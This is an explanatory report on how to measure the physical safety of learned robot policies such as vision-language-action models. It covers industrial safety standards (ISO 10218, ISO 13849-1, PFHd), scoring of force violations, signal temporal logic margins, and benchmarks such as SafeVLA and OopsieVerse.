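# Safety metrics for learned robot policies and thresholds from industrial safety standards

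## Background: learned robot policies and what safety standards ask of a machine

A learned robot policy is a controller trained on recorded data or by trial and error, whereas a conventional industrial robot follows rules that an engineer wrote. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a verbal instruction such as "put the mug on the tray" and output robot movements. Researchers build them so that one robot can do many tasks in places that nobody has laid out for it, such as kitchens and warehouses with mixed stock.

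Machine safety is a much older discipline than robot learning. It developed around presses, saws and caged robot arms, and its standards cover who could get hurt, how badly, and how reliably the protective equipment works. Anyone who wants to let a learned policy work near people has to relate these standards to robot-learning results. This is difficult because the standards assess robot applications and safety functions, while robot-learning papers mostly report whether the robot completed its task.

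### From camera images to motion

A VLA model works in a loop. It receives images from one or more cameras, the instruction as text and usually the current positions of the robot's joints. A neural network turns patches of the images and pieces of the text into lists of numbers, combines them and produces an action. For an arm with a gripper, an action is often seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for the gripper. Many policies predict a short sequence of actions at once, so that the arm keeps moving while the network computes the next sequence. A conventional controller then converts the actions into motor commands, the arm moves, the cameras record the new scene and the loop starts again.

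In symbols, a policy π with trained parameters θ maps the observation o at time t and the instruction ℓ to an action:

a_t = π_θ(o_t, ℓ)

Training on human demonstrations adjusts θ to minimize the average of L(π_θ(o_i, ℓ_i), a_i) over all recorded moments i, where L measures the gap between the action the policy predicts and the one the demonstrator took. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, instead maximizes reward, which usually comes from finishing the task. Neither objective includes a term for contact force or distance to a person unless someone adds one. The policy can learn a demonstrator's caution only to the extent that it shows in the recorded movements.

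In a hand-written program, a reviewer can find the line that sets the maximum speed, but none of the millions or billions of parameters in a VLA model is a speed limit. So people judge learned policies by running them.

Researchers usually test a policy in a series of trials, also called rollouts or episodes. Each trial is one attempt at a task. A researcher places the objects, gives the instruction and lets the policy run until it reaches the goal, time runs out or someone stops the robot. In simulation, a few lines of code typically check success by comparing an object's final position with its target. On a real robot, a person often judges success against a written criterion. The researcher then resets the scene, moves the objects a little and repeats. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot reached the goal, so 45 successes in 50 trials is 90%. Some laboratories also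 give partial credit for stages of a task.

A goal check of this kind checks only the final positions of objects. An arm that puts the mug on the tray after pressing a bystander's hand against the table scores the same as an arm that touched nobody, while a policy that freezes halfway fails its trial but hurts no one. A new version of a policy can therefore raise the success rate while the danger to people rises, falls or stays the same.

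### Hazard, harm and risk

The basic vocabulary of machine safety comes from ISO 12100, the general standard on safe machine design and risk assessment. *Harm* is physical injury or damage to health. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm or a sharp edge on a gripper. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people come near the hazard, how likely a dangerous event is while they are there, and whether they could get out of the way.

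In the mug example, the moving arm is the hazard. A worker exposes her hand to it when she reaches across to straighten the tray. The arm keeps moving when it should have stopped and crushes her finger, which is the harm. This can happen whether or not the mug reaches the tray.

*Risk assessment* is the procedure for working through such chains. The assessor defines the limits of the machine (its purpose, users, space and foreseeable misuse), identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each and decides whether it needs reducing. Designers then reduce risk in a set order. They remove or weaken the hazard if they can, add safeguards against the remaining risk, and warn users about any risk the safeguards leave. The scope of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, follows the same order, listing inherently safe design, risk reduction measures and information for use (ISO, 2025).

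The first step is the difficult one for a VLA model. A welding robot does the welds in its program, whereas a VLA model accepts any sentence that someone types or speaks, including a request to hand over the knife. ISO 10218-2, the companion standard for whole robot applications, covers intended use and misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator" (ISO, 2025), meaning the firm that builds the robot into a working installation. A risk estimate means little without operating conditions, which are the tasks, objects, people, places and speeds for which the assessment holds. The software of a general-purpose policy does not supply these limits, so someone has to write them down.

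### Safety functions, performance levels and PFHd

A *safety function* is a machine function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. One example is a monitored stop, in which a scanner detects a person crossing a line and the control system halts the arm. This function can fail by stopping the arm for no reason, which interrupts production, or by not stopping it when a person is there. The standards grade the second kind of failure, called a dangerous failure.

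ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades the reliability of a safety function with a *performance level* (PL) from a to e, where e is the most reliable. Each level corresponds to a band of *PFHd*, the average probability per hour that the safety function fails dangerously. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. The two scales correspond as follows for functions that work continuously or are called on frequently.

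| Performance level | PFHd (per hour) | At the upper limit, one dangerous failure in | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 333,000 hours | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours | 3 |

SIL 4 has no counterpart among the performance levels.

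Risk assessment determines which level a function needs. The decision tree in ISO 13849-1 branches on whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether the person could avoid the harm. The results range from PL a, for slight injury, rare exposure and a good chance of avoiding harm, to PL e, for serious injury, frequent exposure and hardly any chance of avoiding it. The designer then has to show that the function reaches this required performance level, often written PLr.

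Engineers calculate PFHd rather than measure it by running the machine for a million hours. The calculation uses how long components last before a dangerous failure, what share of those failures the system detects by itself, and how the circuit is built. The standard sorts circuit structures into *categories* (B, 1, 2, 3 and 4). In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, which in practice usually means two channels that check each other. Software does not wear out like a relay and has no comparable failure rate, so the standard instead sets requirements for how people specify, write and test the code.

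PFHd covers only the protective function, so it is not an accident rate, though it is easy to mistake for one. A failed stop can injure someone only if the arm is doing something dangerous at that moment and a person is within reach.

The required levels for industrial robots changed recently. Under the 2011 editions of ISO 10218, safety-related control functions had to meet PL d with a category 3 structure, almost regardless of what they did. The 2025 editions have "largely" abandoned that rule, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by Matthias Umbreit, who is active in ISO's robotics committee. An annex to Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function of an industrial robot application and gives each a default level. The default is PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop. It is PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop, which a safeguard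 such as a scanner triggers, and for the function that holds the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. A designer may depart from the default after a fuller risk assessment, which Part 2 explains how to do and which requires more paperwork.

Other accounts of the revision are consistent with this one. The main changes listed in the foreword to ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) include a division of robots into Class I and Class II for functional safety requirements and a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. Class I is for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and Umbreit says the usual requirement for them is PL b, which the old rule would not have allowed. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes the revision as making explicit the functional safety requirements that had been implied. The practical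 change may be smaller than "abandoned" suggests, because three of the four functions in Umbreit's published extract still have PL d as their default.

### Two different objects of measurement

A typical robot-learning paper reports 90% success in 50 trials, which at two minutes a trial is 100 minutes of operation. A typical requirement in a safety standard is PL d for the protective stop, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. These figures differ greatly in scale. They also measure different things, which is the larger problem. The success rate is the share of the policy's attempts that reach the goal, while PFHd is the rate of dangerous failures per hour in a separate piece of protective equipment. Neither can be calculated from the other, so a 99% success rate does not give a policy a performance level, and a PL d stop function is not evidence that the policy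 can do its task.

The standards also define the thing under assessment differently. ISO 10218-1 treats a robot as "partly completed machinery", because an arm without a gripper, a workpiece and a job has no definite set of hazards. Part 2 covers the application, meaning the robot together with its tools, task and surroundings. The 2025 edition of Part 1 therefore does not use the term "collaborative robot" for robots that share work with people, and its introduction reserves the word "collaborative" for the application: "Only the application can be developed, verified and validated as a collaborative application."

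The same reasoning applies to learned policies, although none of the main changes listed in that foreword concerns machine learning. A policy has the same parameters whether it moves foam blocks or kitchen knives across a table, and it could have the same success rate, but these are different applications with different risks. ISO 10218 provides no way to validate a claim that "the model is safe" if the claim doesn't specify a robot, tool or place.

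Research on robot safety has not closed this gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. It found that most concentrated on physical safety and gave less attention to standardisation, and that research lagged in adopting the key safety standards. Because the review covered humanoid robots, it is only indirect evidence about learned policies in general. However, the studies it reviewed were about safety, and papers about task performance probably engage with the standards even less.

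### The standards and where they stand in late 2026

Machine safety standards come in three layers. Type A standards set out basic concepts for all machines, as ISO 12100 does. Type B standards deal with one aspect of safety across many machines, and ISO 13849-1 is one of these. Type C standards cover one family of machines and take precedence where they differ from the other two. Both parts of ISO 10218 are type C. The standards that matter most for learned policies are these:

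| Standard | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots as partly completed machinery | Published February 2025; EU harmonised standard since September 2026 |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Industrial robot applications and robot cells | Published February 2025; EU harmonised standard since September 2026 |
| ISO/TS 15066:2016 | Limits and methods for people and robots sharing a workspace | Most of its requirements now in ISO 10218-2:2025 |
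| ISO 13849-1:2023 | Reliability of safety functions in machine control systems | Published |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Service robots | Current edition; replacement awaiting final approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | Draft |

A *harmonised standard* is one whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows it, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts of ISO 10218:2025 this status under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. Umbreit recalls that publication was in doubt when the standards came out, because a ruling by the European Court of Justice had left a copyright question unresolved. The decision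 adds the 2025 editions without deleting the 2011 ones, so both are listed for now.

The same decision repeals the entire list from 20 January 2027, when the EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive. Standards will then need a new listing under the Regulation. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission expected to publish a first list before the end of 2026, with the vast majority of the current standards on it. Some may be listed with restrictions if they do not cover the Regulation's new requirements, such as protecting control systems against corruption. Anyone who plans to rely on ISO 10218:2025 in Europe after January 2027 should check the new list for the standard and any restrictions on it.

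One item in that article directly concerns machine learning. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies for new standards on machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and on safety functions that depend on such components. These were among the priority standards due by 20 January 2026, not all of which the bodies delivered on time. Whether a policy whose parameters no longer change after training counts as self-evolving is a legal question that belongs with the duties that follow release.

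ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, contained the limits on force and pressure in contact between a robot and a person. Those limits are now in ISO 10218-2, which is the text to cite for new work. People still cite ISO/TS 15066 by name, which can confuse newcomers, and ISO's page for ISO 10218-2 still describes the specification as a complement to the new standard.

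ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public and where the people present are working adults. It does not apply to service robots, consumer products or healthcare, so a VLA model that folds laundry in someone's home falls outside it, even if it controls an industrial-looking arm. Part 2 does not exclude robots on mobile platforms, but it lists mobility among the hazards it does not cover. The standard can therefore cover a factory humanoid's arm work but not its walking. In a comment under The Robot Report's article, Akshay Chalana read the new edition the same way and added that the previous one had excluded mobile platforms altogether.

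ISO 13482 covers robots in homes, shops and other places open to the public. The new edition will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical use. According to ISO, it sets its requirements by considering the conditions of physical contact between people and robots. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and the draft was still at that stage in June 2026. The most recent report, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), is dated 21 September and lists the new edition as unpublished. It is a machine-written summary of a guide in a French trade magazine, which is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with ISO's records. The 2014 edition is therefore still in force, and it predates VLA models by nearly a decade.

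None of these standards fully covers robots that have to keep their balance. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, ISO 13482 leaves out industrial settings, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots with actively controlled stability. ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced, and so "could become unstable in the absence of power". Cutting the power is an ordinary way to make a fixed arm safe, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

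ISO 25785-1 was at the committee-draft stage in June 2026, with a further part on applications to follow. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component supplier with a seat in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. The September summary by Le Fil Robotique reports no publication date. It advises buyers to settle where the robot will work, what it will do and whom it will meet before they talk to a manufacturer, because the same humanoid can come under one set of standards on a production line and another as a service robot.

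## Choosing what to measure for each use of the robot

After writing down the operating conditions, a team uses the risk assessment to list the hazards. For each hazard, it then needs a quantity it can record during a trial. The choice is easy for some hazards, but others have several candidate quantities, and the team's choice can change which of two policies ranks higher.

### From hazards to quantities

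For an arm that may strike or press on a person, the obvious quantity to measure is contact force, in newtons (N), but peak force alone doesn't describe a contact well. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, recommend bounds on the size of the force, on how fast it changes and on its impulse (force added up over time), with separate limits for fragile surfaces and no-touch zones. Pressure also depends on the contact area. A force of 50 N produces a pressure of 2 N/cm² through a soft pad of 25 cm², but 100 N/cm² through a gripper corner of 0.5 cm². For a blow, engineers also look at the energy that passes into the body part. An arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy.

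When the aim is to prevent contact, the quantities to measure are distance and speed. *Task-Agnostic Adaptation for Safe Human-Robot Handover* (2022) compared the minimum distance between robot and person with a safety margin while two different arms delivered a power drill and a metal workpiece. It is best to record distance and speed together, because a person half a metre from a stationary arm is in less danger than one at the same distance from an arm approaching at 1 m/s.

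Measuring damage to property requires tracking objects, including how far the robot displaced things outside its task, how far a held cup tilted, and whether a held object slipped or dropped. For the robot itself, joint torque shows overload and can also reveal that an arm is pushing against something outside the cameras' view. For walking robots, falls also need to be measured.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, write the distance to a force limit as a fraction:

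ρ_F(t) = 1 − F(t) / F_max

The value is positive while the force is below its limit, zero at the limit and negative during a violation. The same form works for pressure, compression, transferred energy or acceleration, each with its own limit. It covers only blunt impact and sustained contact, so clamping, sharp edges, tools, heat, electricity and chemicals need other criteria. The limit also depends on the person. For contact near a premature infant's head or airway, Pagliarani and colleagues ask for evidence specific to that vulnerability.

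Measuring many of these quantities requires extra hardware. *FRAME* (Wagh and Rudrasamudram) provides an open-source library of more than 15 robot metrics, including collision rate and obstacle proximity. It tests two policies on a physical arm but leaves the safety metrics for future experiments because they need contact or proximity sensors. What a sensor can detect also depends on its position. *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (Yuan, Held and colleagues, 2026) uses a force-torque sensor at the wrist, tactile sensors in the fingertips or joint-torque measurements in the hand, depending on the contact. A wrist sensor measures loads on the hand and tool, but it misses a forearm hitting someone's shoulder because that load doesn't pass through the wrist.

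### Seven ways to score a trial

Suppose a trial has T time steps of length Δt. F_t is the contact force at step t, F_max is the limit, and v_t is 1 if F_t exceeds F_max and 0 otherwise. Across N trials, S_i is 1 if trial i reached its goal, and U_i is 1 if it contained at least one violation. The formulas below use force, but most also apply to tilt, torque or displacement. For distance, the inequality is reversed because the danger is a value that is too small.

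| Score | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Collision count | Number of steps with b_t = 1 and b_(t−1) = 0, where b_t is 1 during unwanted contact | Separate unwanted contacts in a trial |
| Cumulative safety cost | Σ_k Σ_t c_k,t, where c_k,t is the cost of violation type k at step t | Total cost of a trial |
| Violation rate | (1/N) Σ_i U_i | Share of trials with any violation |
| Success without violation | (1/N) Σ_i S_i (1 − U_i) | Share of trials that reach the goal cleanly |
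| Force-constrained success rate | (1/N) Σ_i S_i × [peak force in trial i ≤ F_max] | The same, with force as the only safety criterion |
| Worst-case margin | min over t of (F_max − F_t) | Distance from the limit at the worst moment |
| Time above the limit | Δt Σ_t v_t | Duration of violations in a trial |

The success-but-unsafe rate is (1/N) Σ_i S_i U_i. Added to success without violation, it gives the ordinary success rate.

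"Violation rate" is ambiguous, because some researchers divide by time steps instead of trials. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, use the share of frames in which the force exceeds a limit. A policy that exceeds its limit for one step in every 500-step trial has a violation rate of 100% by trial and 0.2% by step. Anyone who quotes such a rate should state the denominator.

Definitions of force-constrained success vary just as much, so two policies with "90% force-constrained success" may have met very different requirements. *Ensuring Force Safety in Vision-Guided Robotic Manipulation via Implicit Tactile Calibration* (2024) counts a success only if the peak force stays within 20 N, on the assumption that larger forces would damage both the robot and the object. It also has a more lenient measure that treats a test as safe if at least 95% of its states (80% in another version) satisfy a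 force condition. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with a limit of 30 N and a window of three consecutive steps. *Contact Harness* (2026) applies a limit of 50 N in some of its tests to the largest force that lasts at least 0.2 seconds.

Some benchmarks make safety part of the task. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), in a test of how well the language model GPT-6 Astra controls robots, counts handling a piece of jelly as a success only if the jelly stays undamaged throughout. This definition is sensible, but it gives a score of zero both to a robot that never moved and to one that crushed the jelly. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting safe successes, unsafe successes and unsafe failures separately. Its baseline models had unsafe successes in 6 to 12% of trials and unsafe failures in 15 to 37%, so counting only unsafe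 successes would have missed most of their unsafe trials.

Interventions need to be counted separately from violations. If an operator stops the arm just before it hits someone, the trial contains no violation, and its record looks as clean as that of a careful policy. Pei (2026) proposes recording interventions, force and damage along with the outcome in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*.

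### One rule in signal temporal logic

The worst-case margin comes from *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for rules about measurements over time. It extends an older logic for timed events to continuous signals such as force, as *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a 2016 paper, explains. An STL rule combines inequalities with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time window. "Force stays under 100 N for the whole trial" becomes:

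always_[0,T] (F < 100 N)

Such a rule has a yes/no verdict and a margin, which the STL literature calls *robustness*. At a single moment, the margin is 100 − F_t. For "always", the 2017 paper *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* defines the margin as the smallest of these values over the window.

In an invented trial, five force readings taken 0.1 seconds apart are 40, 90, 140, 80 and 30 N. With a limit of 100 N, the margins are 60, 10, −40, 20 and 70 N. The smallest margin is −40 N, so the trial breaks the rule, and the force was 40 N over the limit at its worst moment.

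Signal temporal logic (STL) is more complicated than necessary for checking one fixed limit, which only requires finding the signal's maximum. It is more useful for rules such as "whenever a person comes within half a metre, the arm stops within 0.3 seconds", which involve two signals and a deadline. The margin of an "eventually" rule is the largest margin in its time window, and the margin of two rules joined by "and" is the smaller of their two margins.

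That last step requires comparable units, because a margin of −40 N can't be compared directly with one of −2 cm. Pagliarani and colleagues divide each margin by its limit, so −40 N against a limit of 100 N becomes −0.4. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides by the gap between the limit and a second, severe value. Both methods involve a choice about how many newtons are as bad as a centimetre, and the write-up should state that choice.

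### What each score leaves out

Three variations on the invented trial show how much the choice of score matters. The limit is still 100 N and the readings are still 0.1 seconds apart.

| Trial | Force at each step (N) | Violation? | Steps above limit | Summed excess (N) | Worst-case margin (N) | Time above limit (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief blow | 40, 90, 140, 80, 30 | Yes | 1 | 40 | −40 | 0.1 |
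| Slight excess | 40, 90, 101, 80, 30 | Yes | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Repeated light excess | 110, 110, 110, 110, 30 | Yes | 4 | 40 | −10 | 0.4 |
| Sustained press | 40, 140, 140, 140, 30 | Yes | 3 | 120 | −40 | 0.3 |

A yes/no verdict treats all four trials the same, although one exceeded the limit by 1 N and another by 40 N. The summed excess separates those two, but it is 40 N for both the blow and the repeated light excess. Counting the steps above the limit is worse here, because it gives the light excess a score of 4 and the blow a score of 1. The worst-case margin correctly ranks the blow as worse than the light excess, but it is −40 N for both the blow and the press, so it cannot distinguish a gripper that knocks a finger from one that clamps it. Time above the limit separates the blow from the press, but not from the 1 N excess.

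Rules that tolerate short peaks need particular care. They are a reasonable way to filter out sensor noise, but a collision with a person is often short too. In the brief blow, the largest force that lasts at least 0.2 seconds, or two readings here, is only 90 N, so that trial passes. It also passes a rule that requires 80% of readings to be under the limit. In the simulated tabletop trials of Fan and colleagues, the median violating trial stayed above its force limit for only one control step at a time. A rule that ignored peaks shorter than several steps would have missed at least half of the violating trials.

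Averages are no better, because an injury limit applies to the worst moment and a plain mean lets low forces in the rest of the trial offset it. The mean force is 76 N in the blow and 98 N in the press, both under the limit. Averaging can be useful in some other control problems, and *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) develops a margin based on it.

Worst-case margin and time above the limit together distinguish all four trials. A team that stores the raw force readings can calculate both afterwards and apply a new limit without running the robot again.

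### SafeVLA: a cost of 1 for each violation

A well-known safety result for VLA models uses a sum as its metric. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a policy by trial and error under explicit safety constraints and reported a cumulative cost 83.58% lower than that of the best earlier method.

They tested it in simulated houses, where a mobile robot with an arm had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The tests used 200, 171 and 172 scenes respectively, with at most 600 steps per trial. The software checked for five types of violation: collisions in tight corners, collisions with obstacles that the robot had seen earlier but no longer had in view, disturbance of fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and contact with dangerous equipment. The cost of a trial τ with L steps is

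CC(τ) = Σ_k Σ_t c_k(s_t, a_t), for k = 1 to 5 and t = 0 to L − 1

where s_t is the state of the scene and a_t the robot's action. Each c_k is 1 at a step with a violation of type k and 0 otherwise. A violation that unfolds over several steps, such as toppling a neighbouring glass, adds 1 at its last step.

Training maximizes task reward while keeping the expected cost below a budget b. A multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and after each round it changes in proportion to the overshoot:

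λ_new = λ_old + α (average cost − b)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Zhang and colleagues set the budget, b, at 20% of the cost at which the earlier method, FLaRe, levelled off. The budget is therefore based on another policy's behaviour and has no connection to an injury or damage limit.

| Average cost per trial | FLaRe (task reward only) | FLaRe with costs subtracted from reward | SafeVLA |
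|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.356 | 4.755 | 1.854 |
| Pick up an object | 7.076 | 7.496 | 0.372 |
| Find and pick up | 43.364 | 18.190 | 8.084 |
| Sum | 62.796 | 30.441 | 10.310 |

SafeVLA's 83.58% reduction relative to FLaRe is the fall from 62.796 to 10.310 in totals summed over three tasks. The longest task supplies more than two thirds of the baseline total, and the reductions for the separate tasks are 85%, 95% and 81%. The size of the reduction depends more heavily on the choice of baseline. FLaRe's training included no safety signal, and compared with the version that had one, SafeVLA's reduction is 66%. That version reached its goals less often, whereas SafeVLA succeeded slightly more often than plain FLaRe on all three tasks. The improvement is therefore real within this test.

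The total also doesn't show which types of violation decreased. In a breakdown by type, the total fell from FLaRe's 12.01 to 1.77, and corners and blind spots account for 97% of that fall. A robot stuck against a door frame can add a unit of cost at every step, so one such episode can outweigh many rarer events. The cost of contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per trial, which over 200 trials would be 13 units instead of 4. That increase may be chance, but it isn't visible in the total. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement consistent across all five types, which is true compared with the model they started from but not compared with FLaRe.

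They give every violation the same weight because severity depends on context. For example, broken laboratory glassware may be worse than a dropped cup at home. They say that severity weights would be crucial in real deployment. None of the five violation types concerns a person. They report demonstrations of the policy on a physical robot but give no cost figures for them.

Two checks in the SafeVLA evaluation are worth copying. The first used practically impossible tasks, so that success could not mask unsafe behaviour. FLaRe's average safety cost rose to 71.68 in these tests, while SafeVLA's was 2.20. In the second, the language model GPT-4 searched the logs for unsafe behaviour outside the original list. It proposed five more types, including falling objects and aimless spinning, but the original rules had already flagged at least 95% of the cases. Since the logs came from the same simulator,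 whose houses have no people in them, this result supports the list only for such houses.

A budget for average cost allows an occasional trial with very high cost. A policy can meet a budget of 1 per trial by running 99 trials with no cost and one with a cost of 100. *ShieldVLA* (2026) makes the related criticism that soft penalties on expected cost often leave residual violations or make the policy too cautious. Its method estimates which states the robot can still recover from and pursues reward only within them. The paper still uses cumulative cost to compare its method with SafeVLA, and reports a 57% reduction on average over five benchmarks.

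### OopsieVerse: damage as lost health

*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), a framework for household simulation, centers on severity weights. The robot and every object start with a health of 100 and lose points as they take damage, down to 0. An object's health equals the health of its worst part, so a cabinet with a broken door counts as broken.

Mechanical damage starts from the contact forces on a part. The software splits them into a component along the part's acceleration, F∥, which stands for impact, and a remainder, F⊥, which stands for squeezing and pressing. It then calculates a load and a loss of health at each step:

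load = α F∥ + β F⊥
damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

The weights α and β depend on what the object tolerates. A paper cup, for example, survives a fall better than a squeeze. Λ sets how quickly damage builds up above the threshold. Fragile objects have a lower threshold and a higher Λ. Heat damage builds up in the same way from temperatures outside a tolerated range, and liquid damage from the number of liquid particles that touch a part.

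This is a summed excess with a weight for each object, so a brief blow and a repeated light excess can lose the same number of points. Suppose a glass loses 0.1 points at each step for every newton above 100 N. In the invented example, it loses 4 points from the brief blow, 4 from the repeated light excess and 12 from the sustained press. In their imitation-learning tests, Balaji and colleagues called a success safe if every object stayed above 95 points, and only the press would fail under that rule.

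They also tested NVIDIA's GR00T, a VLA model, without further training for these tasks. For this test, they counted a success as safe only if it caused no damage. GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of trials but did so without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of trials, and without damage in 8%. When moving an item from the counter to the microwave, it succeeded in 20% of trials and caused no damage in any of them, but average health across all trials was still only 29 because of damage done in the failed trials.

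The meaning of these percentages depends on the thresholds, which users set by hand for each object. A rate of 4% may mean that the robot wrenches the door or that the threshold is too strict. Balaji and colleagues describe their damage models as approximations. Their best evidence comes from a real arm that shelved a cereal box and poured water, with 20 trials per policy. A policy trained only on demonstrations with little simulated damage behaved unsafely in 15% of trials, against 75% for a policy trained without damage information. Health scores were not available on the real arm, so they judged these trials by visible damage, such as toppled objects or water on a laptop. The result shows that simulated damage can help train safer policies, but nobody has shown that the scores match specific levels of real damage, for example that a glass at 95 is intact and a glass at 90 is chipped.

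### Metrics for four uses

OopsieVerse doesn't give people a health score, and SafeVLA's rules don't include forces, so neither would be adequate for a factory cell. A factory's force limits would do little to protect glassware in a kitchen. The following metrics are a reasonable starting set for four uses.

| Use | What to record | Sensors | Hazards left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory cell | Contact force and pressure by body region; worst margin and time above limit; minimum distance together with speed | Joint-torque or force-torque sensors; a force and pressure measuring device for test contacts; area scanner; joint encoders | Sharp workpieces; parts that fly out of the gripper; trapping points that nobody tested |
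| Home kitchen | Displacement of other objects; tilt, slips and drops of the held object; force on furniture; object temperature; contact with people | Cameras with object tracking; wrist force-torque sensor; thermal camera; contact sensors on the arm | Children and pets out of view; spoiled or contaminated food; cleaning fluid in a drinking glass |
| Care or hand-over | Gripper-to-hand distance; speed near the person; force and pressure by body region; pull at the moment of release; direction of any blade or point | Depth camera with hand tracking; tactile skin; wrist force-torque sensor | Wrong medicine; a drink too hot for this person; unusually fragile skin; fright |
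| Walking robot | Falls per hour; distance to the nearest person, compared with the robot's height; body tilt; joint torque; dropped loads | Motion sensor in the trunk; force sensors in the feet; joint-torque sensors; cameras | Injury from a fall onto someone; people who trip while getting out of the way; falls after a power cut, unless someone tests them |

The number of falls is a poor metric on its own, because falls are rare in a short test and a fall in an empty room counts the same as one beside a child. A robot 1.7 metres tall can reach roughly that far when it topples, so the time people spend within that distance is worth recording even if the robot never falls.

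Researchers often ask people how safe they felt during hand-overs. In *Intent-Handover* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2025), 30 people received objects from a robot that could grip each object so that the part they needed to hold was free, and could keep its gripper away from their hand. Leaving that part free raised trust, and avoiding the hand raised perceived safety. Such ratings matter for whether people will use the robot, but they don't measure physical safety, because a person may feel safe with a robot that is about to hurt them.

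The hardest dangers to measure depend on what an object is. Suppose a robot offers someone a kitchen knife blade first. Contact force is zero, the gripper stays at a distance from the person, the arm moves slowly, nothing falls over and the task succeeds. Kim and colleagues class such cases under semantic safety, which covers hazardous instructions, misunderstood goals and unstated constraints. The request "Give me the knife" doesn't specify that the handle should come first, because a human helper would not need to be told.

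A team that foresees a danger can turn it into a measurement, such as "the blade points away from the person whenever the knife is within a metre of them". This needs a camera system that can tell blade from handle, and that system's errors will affect the measurement. SafeVLA has a simpler rule for dangerous equipment, which checks whether the robot touched anything on a list that includes gas, handsaws and grenades. Such a list works for objects the robot should never touch, but not for knives in a kitchen, which the robot has to pick up.

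Someone has to review the trials to find dangers that nobody foresaw. *ShieldVLA* uses a vision-language model for part of this work, scoring the robot's behaviour against a written rubric. The model can review far more video than people could watch, but its scores are judgements and can be wrong in ways that a force reading cannot. Before relying on them, a team should have people label a sample of the same trials, including some with planted errors such as a knife offered blade first, and count how many errors the model misses.

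## Deriving force, speed and distance limits from the standards

Most trial scores compare a measurement with a limit, so a badly chosen limit makes those scores unreliable. The usual limits for contact between robots and people at work come from ISO/TS 15066 and are now included in ISO 10218-2. They apply only to the human body, so limits for property damage have to come from other sources.

Under *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch someone while it is moving, but the force and pressure of the contact must stay below set limits, which in turn limit the robot's speed. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot must slow down or stop before it can reach anyone, which requires a minimum distance between them. Both calculations are short, but some of their inputs are less certain than their inclusion in a standard suggests.

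### From pain tests to force and pressure limits

The calculation of a speed limit starts from limits on pressure and force. The pressure limits come from tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small metal probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the point at which pressure turned into slight pain, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of the limits' origins by Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli. The force limits rest on weaker evidence. The research institute of DGUV, the German accident insurers' umbrella organisation, searched the literature and databases for injury data and applied estimated factors, according to DGUV's web page *Medical/biomechanical requirements*.

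ISO/TS 15066 sets its limits at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, as Behrens and Pliske (2019) note in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a report for the same insurers. By that level, 75% of the volunteers had already reported pain, though the figure is easily misread as the share of people spared from pain.

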